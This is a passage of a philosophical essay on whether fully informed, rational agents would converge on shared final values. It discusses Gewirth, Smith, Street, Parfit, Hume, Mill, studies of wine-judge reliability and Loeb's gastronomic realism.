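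Ngo's main example is an egoist who cares only about his own pleasure and then comes to accept Parfit's view of personal identity. On this view, being the same person over time is a matter of degree. Memories, intentions and character traits link a woman at thirty to the woman she is at eighty, and there can be more or fewer of these links. The egoist had aimed at the pleasure of his one future self, but he no longer thinks there is exactly one. Ngo expects a reasonable egoist to start placing some value on the experiences of people who are partly him. A utilitarian who wants as much pleasure as possible for everyone has little to revise, so the egoist's values move closer to the utilitarian's, though Ngo grants that they may still be quite different.

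This is an exception to the separation of beliefs and wants. The egoist learned something about persons, and his final value changed because its old description no longer referred to anything definite. But what he learned doesn't settle which value should replace the old one. He might value future pleasure in proportion to how closely the person who feels it is linked to him now. He could then care less about his own old age without caring more about strangers. Or he might decide that he had cared all along about the pleasure felt in this particular body.

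Ngo gives another example of values diverging, in which two people start with nearly the same values and improve their concepts in the same way. Both think it wrong to coerce anyone, and both come to see a person as a collection of smaller agents that care about different things, such as career, relationships and morality. One still forces himself to do his duty. The other decides that it is also coercion when his moral side uses guilt to get its way, so he lets it influence him less.

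Whether better concepts lead to agreement therefore depends on which ways of restating a value are reasonable. Some are clearly unreasonable. Ngo thinks most of us would call a person irrational if she said that souls are no longer a meaningful concept but that she still values people's souls. But this example doesn't rule out any of the egoist's options. Ngo is more hopeful about agreement on what is rational than on what is moral.

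Ngo was encouraged by functional decision theory, the proposal that an agent should choose as if it were deciding what every agent with the same decision procedure will do. Suppose a selfish agent plays a game against an exact copy of itself, and each can gain by cheating the other. Under this theory, the agent should cooperate, because the copy will do whatever it does. Ngo points out that selfish agents who reason this way can act much more like altruists. But they still want the same things as before, and they value cooperation only instrumentally, because it helps them get those things.

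R. M. Hare, a British philosopher, thought that imagination could connect knowledge and desire more directly. *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith, 2025) explains the principle he relied on in his later work, which is that if I know how strongly I would want something in some situation, then I now want, just as strongly, to have it if I am ever in that situation. A landlord who fully imagined being the tenant he was about to evict would want, as strongly as the tenant does, not to be evicted if he were the tenant. If he did this for everyone affected and wanted the same thing done whichever of them he was, he would have to weigh all their desires together. Hare concluded that he would become a utilitarian.

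Hare called his principle a conceptual truth, but Smith replies that it plainly isn't one. Hare could have called it a requirement of rationality instead, but then he would have had to say that some final values are irrational, which he was unwilling to do. Experience also suggests that people can know what others feel without sharing their wishes. A skilled torturer knows how much his victim wants him to stop, and he uses that knowledge.

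### Gewirth's argument

Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, tried to do without sympathy. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that anyone who acts at all must accept a moral principle or contradict herself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the argument from the point of view of a single agent, and its main steps are these:

1. I act for some purpose, and I think it is good.
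2. I need freedom and well-being to succeed in whatever I do, so they are necessary goods for me.
3. I must have freedom and well-being.
4. Other people ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being, so I have a right to them.
5. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
6. All agents with purposes have the same right.
7. I ought to respect other people's freedom and well-being as well as my own.

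In step 1, "good" means only that the agent thinks the purpose is worth achieving, so the step applies to burglars too. Freedom means controlling what one does through unforced choice. Well-being starts with life, health and food. It also includes not being robbed or lied to, and having the means to improve one's abilities, such as education.

Gewirth tries to show that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have certain rights. He doesn't claim to derive the rights themselves from facts about what agents need. If his argument works, rational agents would converge on this principle whether or not the rights exist.

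The most disputed part is the move from "I must have freedom and well-being" to "everyone has a right to them", and most of the difficulty arises between steps 3 and 4. Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), a handout for an ethics course, gives the proof meant to connect these two steps. Suppose others have no obligation to leave my freedom and well-being alone. Then others may take them away, and it is permissible for me not to have them. This contradicts step 3, that I must have them.

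The proof seems to use "must" in two senses. In step 3 it expresses a need, but the contradiction follows only if it expresses a rule about what people are permitted to do. A goalkeeper must stop the ball for her team to win, but she doesn't have to think opposing strikers ought not to shoot.

Bernard Williams made several objections to this step, which Beyleveld reports in *Williams' False Dilemma* before defending Gewirth. If two agents, Albert and Brenda, each want their own freedom, they are equally reasonable in demanding that others not interfere. But Albert's reasons for doing something are not in themselves reasons for Brenda to do anything. Williams also pointed out that Albert wants others to keep out of all his projects, so if wanting this were enough for a right, he would have a right against interference with any project he happened to have. And Albert can decline to make any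 rule about interference. He can want people to leave him alone, and do his best to stop them if they don't, without thinking that interference is either permitted or forbidden.

Williams accepted the later step, that if being an agent is enough to give Albert a right, it is enough to give Brenda one too. Other critics object to this step. They allow Albert to claim a right if it rests on his own interests, but deny that generalising the claim produces a moral right. Bauhn (2024), in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, quotes James Sterba's version of the objection, in which the generalised claim implies that each agent should protect his own freedom, but not that he has a duty to respect anyone else's.

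Bauhn answers that these critics misunderstand prudence. A prudent agent knows that her purposes may change, so she wants to be able to succeed in general, not only at what she is doing now. She therefore thinks of herself as what Bauhn calls a generic agent, and claims her rights as an agent, not as a carpenter or a mountaineer. She then has to grant the same rights to every other agent. Beyleveld similarly argues that Albert can't think of himself as the particular agent he is without thinking of himself as an agent. Whatever Albert must accept as an agent therefore binds him as Albert, and since Brenda is an agent too, her claim has the same basis as his.

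A burglar who might one day want to be a gardener has a reason to look after his general abilities. But he can want everything that any agent would need and want it only for himself, just as Sobel's imaginary rational agents all desired pleasure but each desired only their own. Bauhn admits that a prudent person's interest in other people could lead her to manipulate them. He relies on her identifying with the generic agent to prevent this, but that identification would prevent it only if it already involved caring about other agents' freedom.

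### Smith's ideal agent

Smith has also turned to the nature of agency. He uses two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, to illustrate why he gave up his earlier grounds for expecting convergence. Each studies the other's premises and works hard to make her own beliefs coherent, but Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. Smith could not say which of them started from bad premises without already knowing what is desirable, which convergence was supposed to establish.

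Smith's new argument starts from the idea that some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. For example, a good parasite gets plenty of nourishment from its host, even if people dislike parasites. According to Smith, an agent is something that can find out what the world is like and satisfy its desires in it, and better agents are better at this. An ideal agent has these capacities as fully as possible and has them robustly, meaning that she would not easily lose them if things had been slightly different.

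Suppose an ideal agent uses her capacities well on Friday. Her success depends partly on not having deceived herself or wrecked her own plans on Monday. If she just happened not to want to do either, her success was partly luck and wasn't robust. Smith concludes that on Monday an ideal agent must have a final desire to have the capacities of an agent in the future, and another not to interfere with her later use of them. She also needs self-control, so that she would still act well if apathy weakened these desires.

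Other people can also deceive or obstruct an ideal agent, and she may owe her capacities partly to their help. If they only happened to help, her success again depended on luck. So Smith argues that ideal agents must live among other ideal agents, who all want everyone to have the capacities of an agent and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. Since she is an ideal agent herself, she must want these things too.

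Smith infers that we all have a reason to help others become and remain capable agents, a reason not to interfere with them and, beyond that, a reason to do whatever we like. These reasons can conflict, and he admits that their weights are vague. If he is right, ideal agents share two important final values but can differ in all their others, so one might live for music and another for beekeeping. This is much less than the full convergence his earlier account required, but it would still rule out an ideal agent who was indifferent to everyone else.

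Smith's argument is weakest where it moves from one agent to many. Other people's desire not to interfere protects an ideal agent, while her own desire not to interfere protects them. A dictator's power might seem to protect him just as well, but Smith replies that this protection is fragile, because the dictator could easily have been weaker than his rivals. This shows that the dictator would be safer among people who wished him well, but not that he would be a better agent if he wished them well. Similarly, a parasite would feed more securely if every other creature wanted it to be fed, but nobody thinks a good parasite has to want other parasites to be fed. Smith can say that whether someone is an ideal agent depends partly on the agents around them, but this adds a lot to the standard he began with.

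According to *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, which defends Smith, Michael Bukowski also objects to the premises meant to show that these desires are part of ideal agency, and to the claim that, if they were, they would give anyone reasons.

### Why be an agent?

Constitutivism is the attempt to find reasons in the nature of action or agency. Enoch, its best-known critic, still calls the idea natural and attractive in *Constitutivism*, because it promises to explain reasons without any mysterious facts.

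Suppose a constitutivist proves that nothing counts as an agent unless it has a certain aim. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", which is much like an agent but lacks that aim. If we tell the shmagent that it isn't really acting, it can answer that it doesn't mind. Similarly, if I move chess pieces without trying to checkmate my opponent, perhaps I am not playing chess, but this gives me no reason to play chess instead of the game I am playing. In the same way, Enoch thinks, the aims of agency give us reasons only if we already have a reason to be agents, and the nature of agency can't provide that reason.

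Constitutivists often reply that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already looking for reasons and trying to make up her mind, and only agents do this. Enoch doesn't think inescapability is enough. If kidnappers forced a man to play chess, he couldn't escape the game, but he might still have no reason to care about winning.

*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* replies instead that the nature of agency could give agents genuine reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Parenthood may work like this, since parents have reasons to look after their children even if they had no reason to become parents. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the norms of agency get their authority.

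These replies may well be enough to defend constitutivism as a theory of reasons, but they don't show that agents would converge on the same values. On Smith's view, a woman with no desire to help anyone is still an agent, though she falls short of the ideal. Smith would say that she has reasons to help because her ideal counterpart would want her to. She might understand his argument and agree that she isn't an ideal agent in his sense, but still have no wish to become one. Unless her indifference is itself a mistake in reasoning, she is an informed agent who reasons well and doesn't share the values that Smith thinks every ideal agent must have.

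### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Gibbard's imaginary Caligula, named after a Roman emperor with a reputation for sadism, is another such person, but a much worse one. He wants other people's suffering for its own sake. He knows every non-moral fact, makes no mistakes in logic and has perfectly consistent aims. He is an *ideally coherent eccentric*, an imagined agent who makes no factual or logical mistake but has values almost everyone finds bizarre or monstrous. Sharon Street, an American philosopher who has defended the possibility of such agents, also discusses people who want above all to count blades of grass or to clasp their hands.

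A single possible eccentric would refute the convergence claim in its widest form. Such examples also support the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. But the examples alone can't refute Gewirth or Smith, because Gewirth would say that Caligula contradicts himself whenever he acts, and Smith would say that he isn't an ideal agent. Anyone who describes Caligula as perfectly coherent is assuming that Gewirth is wrong, which seems fair as long as the step from need to right remains unproved.

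Parfit argued that some preferences are irrational in themselves. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows he will regret this, but he doesn't care about the regret either. He has made no mistake about the facts, and he chooses effective means to what he wants. Parfit still thought he was irrational, because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.

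Street argues that this man seems crazy only until we imagine him in detail, a defence Chappell discusses in the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). On one interpretation, the man's preferences change at midnight, so when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. For his earlier self, harming his Tuesday self is then rather like harming another person, which may be wrong but isn't obviously irrational.

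On the other interpretation, he doesn't mind the pain even while he feels it. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that some odd evolutionary history makes him regard pain with detachment every Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk might regard the heat of burning coals. If he hardly suffers on Tuesdays, it makes sense for him to schedule his operations then.

Chappell objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays as such, because he is responding to a difference in how the pain feels. If his captors locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. To separate the day from the feeling, Chappell offers him a choice between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday. On the Tuesday, a machine would make him believe it was Wednesday, so that he couldn't detach himself from the pain.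 If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about Tuesday pain after all. If he chooses the intense suffering, Chappell thinks he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

This is a good objection to the claim that Indy seems sane because we have imagined him properly. He seemed sane because he wasn't suffering much. But Street doesn't need him to seem sane. She could say that a man who chose intense suffering because of the date would be very odd but not mistaken, as long as his values were coherent. Whether she would be right depends on whether a coherent set of values can be mistaken.

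### Is coherence enough?

Someone who thinks reason requires only coherence could try to criticise the Tuesday man for treating like cases differently. If pain is worth avoiding on six days of the week and feels the same on the seventh, he should want to avoid it then too. Smith's early work included a requirement of this sort. But Chappell points out that the man could also remove the inconsistency by becoming indifferent to future agony on every day of the week. This would make his values more uniform but, in Chappell's view, only make him "more consistently irrational".

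Parfit concluded that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, whatever else they want. Chappell defends this against *subjectivists*, who think that all reasons come from the agent's desires. If someone doesn't now want to avoid agony next year, subjectivism seems to imply that he has no reason to prevent it. Sobel replied that subjectivists can also accept that if a person will have a reason to get something later, he has a reason now to help bring it about. Someone in agony next year will certainly want it to stop then, so he has a reason to take precautions today.

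Chappell doubts that this principle is in the spirit of subjectivism, and he thinks it doesn't go far enough. It may give the man a reason to *act*, but it gives him no reason to *want* to avoid the agony. It also depends entirely on what he will happen to desire. It would give the same weight to an equally strong future desire to feel agony without enjoying it, or to count blades of grass. Chappell thinks the desire to avoid agony is warranted in a way that these desires aren't.

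Street replies by asking how we could know that. The blog post *Moral Lottery* (2011) quotes her comparison with a lottery. There are countless possible agents with coherent values, and if there is a moral truth that doesn't depend on any of them, most of them must be wrong about it. We have no independent reason to think we are among the few who are right, so we should conclude that we probably aren't, just as someone with a lottery ticket should conclude that she probably hasn't won. Street takes this as a reason to give up the idea of such a truth.

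The post objects that a realist doesn't have to treat sets of values like tickets in a fair lottery, each with the same chance of being correct. He can think that values on which agony is bad are more likely to be correct than Caligula's. Street would say that this begs the question, because the realist is using his own values to set the odds. That is true, but he may have nothing else to use. We also rely on our own ways of reasoning when we dismiss a possible creature that consistently expects the future to be unlike the past.

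Street has to assume that an agent's value can be mistaken only by the standard of its other values. If so, Caligula has no mistake to correct. But the assumption will not persuade anyone who is already confident that agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it, and most people are more confident of this than of any theory about where reasons come from.

Parfit and Chappell have to assume that there are reasons that don't depend on what anyone wants, and that a person who fails to respond to them is less than fully rational. These assumptions let them say that Caligula is mistaken, but don't show that he would change what he wants. They could make responding correctly to reasons part of the idealisation, but that would assume convergence. They could also say that Caligula doesn't know that agony is bad, but then they need to explain how someone who knows every other fact and has consistent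 beliefs would discover this. Parfit would appeal to careful reflection, but Caligula might reflect for as long as he liked without recognising that agony is bad. Or he might recognise it and, if externalism is true, still want other people to suffer.

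## Is a moral value like a preference for a flavour?

Caligula may seem less puzzling if final values are like tastes in food. Suppose Nadia likes chocolate ice cream better than vanilla, and Tom likes vanilla better than chocolate. They could learn all there is to know about cocoa, vanilla pods and the human tongue, and eat a bowl of each every day for a year. They would probably still order different things, and most people would say that neither had made a mistake. (Philosophers call this a *faultless disagreement*.) Many people think that moral values work in the same way, which suggests an argument:

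1. Two people can know everything relevant about two flavours and reason without error, and still prefer different ones.
2. Final moral values are like preferences for flavours.
3. So two people can know everything relevant and reason without error, and still have different final moral values.

Step 1 is hard to deny. Sobel finds it implausible that every rational agent would like chocolate more than vanilla, or *Seinfeld* more than *Friends*. People are often fully informed about such things already, and their preferences have so little to do with anything else they want that further thought gives them no reason to change. This is a problem for the convergence claim even apart from morality, because the claim covers all final values, and people seem to want the taste of chocolate for its own sake. Smith could have claimed only that rational agents would agree about right and wrong, but he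 tried to show that they would agree in their tastes too.

### Wine for those who like wine

Smith prefers beer to wine. If the local wine bar sells very good wine, a wine drinker has a reason to go there and Smith doesn't. But in the passage Sobel quotes, Smith says he can happily agree that he would have a reason to go there if he preferred wine. He treats the preference as part of a person's circumstances, like whose child was drowning on the left in the beach example.

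Rational agents would then share a conditional desire to have wine if they like wine. Writing thirty years later, Smith explains that he expected every non-moral desire shared by rational agents to be a version of the desire to satisfy whatever desires one happens to have. Their shared moral desires would instead be for things such as people flourishing or receiving equal concern and respect.

Sobel thinks this handles tastes in ice cream just as well as the theory Smith opposes, on which each person's reasons come from their own desires. But if Smith could treat every preference as a circumstance, agreement would be trivial. Caligula and a nurse could agree that whoever enjoys suffering should cause it and whoever hates suffering should relieve it. They would share a conditional desire and still be enemies. Sobel points out that someone who held the opposing theory could accept this kind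 of agreement without changing their view, so it can't be what Smith had in mind. Smith therefore needs some preferences that can't be treated as circumstances, unlike his preference for beer.

### Spinach and cruelty

Sobel draws on Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, because he is willing to eat spinach if he comes to like it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants himself not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. An old joke depends on the same difference. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he can't stand the stuff.

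You can apply the test by imagining that your preference has changed and considering what you now want your changed self to do. Your current preference is a taste if you want your changed self to follow the new one, and an ideal if you want them to keep acting as you do today.

Sobel uses this to work out what Smith's full convergence would require. Rational agents could have any tastes, but they would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and have the same ideals. Suppose Nadia treats keeping her word as an ideal, while Tom keeps his only because he likes to. They behave alike today, but Nadia wants to keep her word even if she stops caring about it, and Tom doesn't. So they want different things for themselves in the same imagined circumstances.

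Requiring fully rational agents to share all their ideals is a severe demand, because it covers personal ideals as well as moral ones. Gibbard calls some personal ideals "existential", meaning that they are choices about what kind of person to be, which the chooser doesn't think reason dictates. If reason did require everyone to share such an ideal, its holder would be wrong to think it optional, and a fully rational agent has no false beliefs. So if full convergence is true, no fully rational agent could have an ideal that they correctly regarded as their own choice. Smith's newer account doesn't require full convergence.

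### Clothes, pork and steak

The test is easy to apply to Sobel's example of dressing well. A man has a taste for dressing well if he would happily wear an old jumper once he stopped caring how he looked, but he has a non-moral ideal if he hopes that he would still put on a good jacket.

Religious purity rules are harder to classify. Daniel and Miriam both refuse pork. Nobody in Daniel's family ate it and the smell turns his stomach, but he would eat it if he got used to the smell. Miriam keeps the dietary law, and wants to go on keeping it even if she comes to love bacon. This suggests that Daniel's refusal is a matter of taste, while Miriam's comes from an ideal. But suppose we ask Miriam what she would want if she lost her faith. She might say that she would then have no reason to avoid pork, in which case her ideal is obedience to God and avoiding pork is a way of obeying. Or she might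 say that she would still want to keep the law, out of loyalty to the people who kept it before her.

The result therefore depends on whether we imagine changing what Miriam enjoys, believes or cares about. This matters for convergence because full information might change her behaviour if she refuses because of a belief about God, but is much less likely to if she refuses out of loyalty.

People disagree about whether eating meat is a matter of taste. Colin likes steak and Priya is a vegetarian. Colin says the choice comes down to preference, and that he would eat lentils if he came to like them better. Priya wants not to eat animals even if she comes to love steak and stops feeling sorry for cattle. Colin's "each to their own" takes one side of the dispute, though it sounds neutral, because Priya thinks the cattle have a stake in what he orders.

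More information might help Colin and Priya, particularly about what cattle feel. But they could agree on all of it and still disagree about whether to treat meat-eating as a taste. Gibbard's test can't show which of them is right, because it only describes how somebody holds a preference. A proud chef might want never to put ketchup on a steak, even if he came to like it, and that would be an ideal. Caligula might want to go on tormenting people even if he grew soft-hearted, which would make his cruelty an ideal too.

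Step 2 of the argument is therefore false as it stands, because many moral values are ideals and preferences for flavours are usually tastes. But this difference doesn't help a defender of convergence. People with different tastes can still share a conditional desire, as beer drinkers and wine drinkers do, but people with opposed ideals can't, because an ideal applies whatever one comes to prefer. So Smith's answer works for preferences about ice cream but doesn't resolve the disagreement between Priya and Colin.

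### Hume's true judges

The argument also assumes that tastes have no standards, so that one person's palate is as good as another's. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume admits that a proverb supports this assumption and that common sense often agrees, but he points out that common sense also rejects it in some cases. Anyone who said that John Ogilby, a minor poet, was Milton's equal would seem as foolish as someone who said that a molehill was as high as a mountain. Hume thought that people treat all tastes as equal only when the things they are comparing are nearly equal.

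Hume's main example comes from *Don Quixote*. Sancho Panza says that two of his kinsmen once gave their opinion of a large cask of wine. Both called it good, but one noticed a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everybody laughed at them until someone emptied the cask and found an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume concluded that some people can detect things that others miss, in poems as well as in wine, and he called this ability delicacy of taste.

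He thought that a good critic, or true judge, needs five things:

- good sense,
- delicacy of taste,
- practice in the art,
- experience of comparing many works, and
- freedom from prejudice.

Hume thought that good judges of beauty are rare, but that where they can be found, their joint verdict is the standard of taste. He expected people to agree about beauty as their judgement improved, because he thought the principles of taste were nearly the same in all human beings. On his view, when two people differ, it is usually because one has a defect to correct.

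The key in the cask shows that both kinsmen tasted something that was really there, but it doesn't show that a hint of iron makes wine worse. If a third man had noticed the iron and enjoyed it, the key would have confirmed that he had tasted accurately too, and he would still have preferred the wine with the key left in.

Hume also allowed that some differences would remain among people with no defects. Some come from temperament, as when a man loves Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, or when one reader likes comedy and another likes tragedy. The rest come from the customs of one's time and country. Hume's contemporaries, for example, had to make an effort to enjoy old poems in which princesses fetch water from the spring. He thought that such preferences were innocent and unavoidable, and that it made no sense to look for a standard to settle them.

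Hume refused to treat moral differences in the same way. He said a reader should forgive old poets their ruffs and farthingales, but not the cruelty they describe without disapproval. He could never enjoy such a poem, even though he could excuse the poet. He also thought that a man who is confident of his moral standard is right not to change his feelings to suit any writer. In Gibbard's terms, Hume treated dress as a matter of taste and humanity as an ideal.

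Hume also doubted that people agree about morality as much as they seem to. Writers of every nation praise justice, prudence and truthfulness, but these words already express praise, so anyone who speaks the language has to agree that these qualities are good. This is the kind of thin agreement that Sobel warned about. The writers still disagree about particular cases. Homer's model of prudence, Ulysses, lies all the time, often for no advantage, while in the French writer Fénelon's epic, the son of Ulysses risks great danger rather than lie.

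Hume's account gives the convergence claim only limited support. He based his standard on how human minds are made, so it covers humans at most, and a creature that sensed the world differently would have no reason to defer to human critics. Identifying the true judges is also a problem. Hume says that who they are is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. That seems right for practice and delicacy, but it is less clear for prejudice and good sense, because people often judge a critic on these points after hearing his verdict. Smith had similar trouble when he tried to exclude moral reasoners guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, since he couldn't define these faults without assuming which conclusions were right.

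### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, proposed a simpler test in *Utilitarianism* to show that some pleasures are better in kind than others, not just longer or more intense. He says one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all the people who have experienced both clearly prefer it, regardless of any feeling that they ought to. If they disagree, the majority's judgment is final. He thought such people prefer pleasures that use the higher faculties, such as intellect and imagination, to merely bodily ones. Mill discounts the opinion of a fool who disagrees, because the fool knows only the lower pleasures.

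Mill's rule about majorities suggests that he didn't count on complete agreement. A vote can settle which pleasure to call better, but it doesn't change what the minority enjoys. If seven of ten people who know both opera and darts prefer opera, the other three still prefer darts.

He also considered people who seem to be counterexamples, such as those who love poetry at twenty and care only for comfort at fifty. He thought they had lost the ability to enjoy the higher pleasures before they took up the lower ones, so they hadn't chosen one over the other. He called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" and said it dies in most young people whose work and company give them no chance to use it.

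That is surely true of some people. But if Mill says it about everyone who ends up preferring comfort, no evidence could count against him, because anyone with that preference would be disqualified as a judge. He needs an independent sign that a person can still enjoy poetry. For example, a retired teacher might still cry at *King Lear* when somebody takes her to see it, but prefer to spend most evenings in the bath. Mill doubted that such a person ever calmly chooses the lower pleasure, but he offered no count of such people. *Books before Chocolate?* (2013) argues that this gap is serious, because Mill treats the preference for higher pleasures as an empirical matter and the evidence he appeals to is inconclusive.

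### Do wine experts agree?

Wine judging gives a rough idea of what practice and comparison do to people's tastes. Judges at competitions have usually tasted thousands of wines, and they award medals on a common scale, so researchers can measure how closely judges agree with each other and how consistent each judge's own scores are.

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, measured how consistently judges score the same wine. From 2005 to 2008, he tested between 65 and 70 judges a year. Each panel of four judges received a series of 30 wines that included sets of three glasses poured from the same bottle. Only about 10 per cent of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10 per cent sometimes gave one glass a bronze and another of the same wine a gold. The judges were more consistent about wines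 they disliked than about wines they liked.

*Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* turns the same idea into a test. A judge passes by giving similar awards to identical wines, and the test is stricter or looser depending on how many neighbouring awards count as similar. The paper calculates the chance of passing each version by luck. When it applies the test to results from a major competition, few judges pass, and many of those who fail have vast experience in the wine trade.

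It would be easy to conclude that experts have different tastes, but inconsistency can make people with the same taste look as if they disagree. Suppose that each score is a judge's settled opinion of the wine plus some random error. Let *r* be the share of the variation in a judge's scores that comes from his settled opinions, and let *c* be the correlation between two judges' settled opinions. If both judges have the same *r* and their errors are unrelated, then

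correlation between their scores = r × c

If *r* is 0.5, the scores of two judges with exactly the same taste (*c* = 1) will correlate at only 0.5. If two judges' scores correlate at 0.3, their settled opinions correlate at 0.6, which is much closer agreement than the medals would lead us to expect. So we can't tell how far experts' tastes differ without knowing how consistently each expert scores the same thing.

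These studies don't refute Hume. A fully idealised taster would make no random errors, and nobody knows how much such tasters would disagree. Hume might also say that nobody can judge 30 wines in a row well, since he asked for a calm mind, close attention and more than one encounter with each work. But the results count against the idea that long experience is enough to bring people's judgments together, since it didn't even make most of these judges consistent with themselves.

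The greater consistency about bad wine suggests that people may find it easier to agree about what is awful than about what is excellent. Something similar may be true in ethics, though a few hundred wine scores can't establish that. Forethought's two moral views agreed about curing diseases and ending extreme poverty, but disagreed about which future would be best.

### Could some food simply be better?

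Gastronomic realism is the view that some foods really are better than others, whatever anyone believes. Loeb (2003), who rejects moral realism, shows in *Gastronomic Realism* that the usual defences of moral realism work about as well for this view, even though it sounds silly.

Moral realists say that we experience some acts as wrong, state moral claims as facts and admit that we can be mistaken. Loeb replies that we treat food the same way. We experience a curry as good, say that the snails were magnificent today and think that only a philistine would prefer cheap syrup to real maple syrup. Moral realists also say that much moral disagreement comes from ignorance and distorted judgment, but these affect judgments about food too. A child who won't taste tripe can't judge whether macaroni cheese is better. Loeb says that his son thought haggis excellent until learning what was in it, which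 was irrelevant, spoiled his judgment. Moral realists point out that people agree about a great deal. People also agree about a lot of food, since nobody recommends eating sand and nearly everybody likes fruit and sweets.

Loeb's comparison with food is a problem for the argument that moral disagreement comes from error. Boyd, Brink and others listed errors that divide people about morality, and Loeb can list similar ones for food. If the moral list were good reason to expect well-informed people to agree about euthanasia, the food list would be good reason to expect them to agree about caviar, which hardly anyone expects. A defender of convergence has to find something in morality that is missing from taste in food.

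Some moral realists rely more directly on how things seem. They say that torturing someone for fun seems wrong whatever anybody thinks about it, and that we should trust such appearances until we have a reason not to. A gastronomic realist can answer that a warm croissant just seems better than a stale one. The best reply is that we tend to stop trusting appearances about food once we learn what causes them. Coriander tastes of soap to some people, partly because of their genes. A cook who learns this will probably keep enjoying coriander, but she will stop thinking that those people are missing something. If she learned that a torturer had unusual genes that made him enjoy screams, she wouldn't conclude that torture was fine for him.

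Loeb mentions a possible difference of this kind in a note. Moral demands seem to apply to people regardless of their preferences, and demands about food ordinarily don't. This difference is a good answer to anyone who thinks moral realism is as silly as gastronomic realism. But it concerns how moral demands seem to the people who accept them, so it gives no reason to think the torturer would come to accept them if he knew more.

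Loeb was at first tempted to argue that moral realism must be absurd because gastronomic realism is, but he decided it was wiser not to judge. He asks what would follow if there were facts about which foods are better and he could reliably recognise them. He might try to improve his diet, and he might learn to enjoy foods he had disliked. But some excellent foods would probably still taste awful to him however hard he tried. He thinks it would be perfectly rational to eat worse food that he enjoyed more.

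He then says the same about morality. Someone could admit that her behaviour makes her a bad Kantian but see no reason to be a Kantian. Even if there are moral facts, she has to decide whether to be guided by them, and she can base that decision only on what she values now.

Loeb's conclusion is more convincing about food than about morality. Most of us think the main point of good food is enjoyment, so it is hard to see why anyone should eat an excellent dish that gives them no pleasure. But our enjoyment isn't the point of not tormenting a cat. Loeb also admits that he is talking about externalist forms of realism, so an internalist could reject the parallel. An externalist could accept it, since two diners can agree that the oysters are the best dish on the menu even if only one of them orders any.

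### Where the comparison fails

A moral value is like a preference for a flavour in that knowing all about an object doesn't by itself settle how much to want it, as the case of Karl and Ines's frogs also showed. But moral values differ from flavour preferences in other ways. Some of these differences are reasons to expect that more knowledge and intelligence would lead agents to share the same values, and others are reasons to doubt it.

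Moral values are more open to argument than tastes. Nobody asks Nadia to justify liking raspberries but not strawberries, whereas someone who thinks it cruel to kick a dog but fine to boil a lobster alive can expect to be asked why. If she can't find a relevant difference, she may change her mind. Smith thinks some final values are under pressure to be general and to fit together, and says Parfit's criticisms show at most that others are exempt. Tastes are the obvious candidates. So people can reason more about moral values than about tastes, which is some reason to expect people who start with similar moral views to move closer together. But as with Parfit's Tuesday man, the pressure has no fixed direction, and the lobster-boiler could also become consistent by caring less about dogs.

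Moral differences are also harder to live with. Nadia and Tom can each have the flavour they like. If Priya eats lentils while Colin eats steak, Colin has what he wants but Priya doesn't, because she cares about what happens to the cattle, and hearing that neither of them had made a mistake wouldn't help her much.

Finally, people don't mind changing their tastes. Tom might gladly take a pill that made him like spinach, which is cheap and good for him. He would refuse one that made him enjoy cruelty, even if he knew he would be happy with the result. People who want to like olives keep eating them until they do, while someone with a moral ideal may avoid experiences that would weaken it. Priya might turn down a job in a steakhouse because she was afraid she would stop minding that people eat meat. Colin might refuse to visit a slaughterhouse because he was afraid the visit would make him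 object to eating meat.

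## What does the word "best" do in a moral argument?

Colin thinks the steak is the best thing on the menu, and Priya thinks the lentils are. They could both be right, because Colin is judging the taste and Priya is also thinking about the cattle. We can't tell whether they disagree until we know what standard each of them is using. One common argument for convergence doesn't mention a standard at all:

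1. A more intelligent agent is better at finding the best option.
2. The moral option is the best option.
3. So a more intelligent agent is better at finding the moral option, and will choose it.

### Two meanings in one argument

Both premises sound true, but "best" can mean either best for the agent's goals or morally best. A clever burglar choosing a house to rob will find the best one for his purpose, with jewellery, no dog and owners who are away, even though the morally best option is not to rob anyone.

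The first premise is plausible because intelligence helps agents get what they want, so "best" there means best by the agent's own goals. In the second premise, it means morally best. An argument that uses a word in two senses but needs it to have only one is an *equivocation*. With both senses spelled out, the premises are that a more intelligent agent is better at finding what serves its own goals, and that the moral option is the morally best one. We can't infer from these premises what the burglar will do.

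We could try to repair the argument by always using "best" to mean best by the agent's own goals. The second premise would then be that acting morally serves everybody's goals better than anything else would. This is partly true, since burglars often go to prison. But a burglar who stays at home because he is afraid of the police values honesty only as a way to avoid prison, and he will steal again if he finds a house where nobody could catch him.

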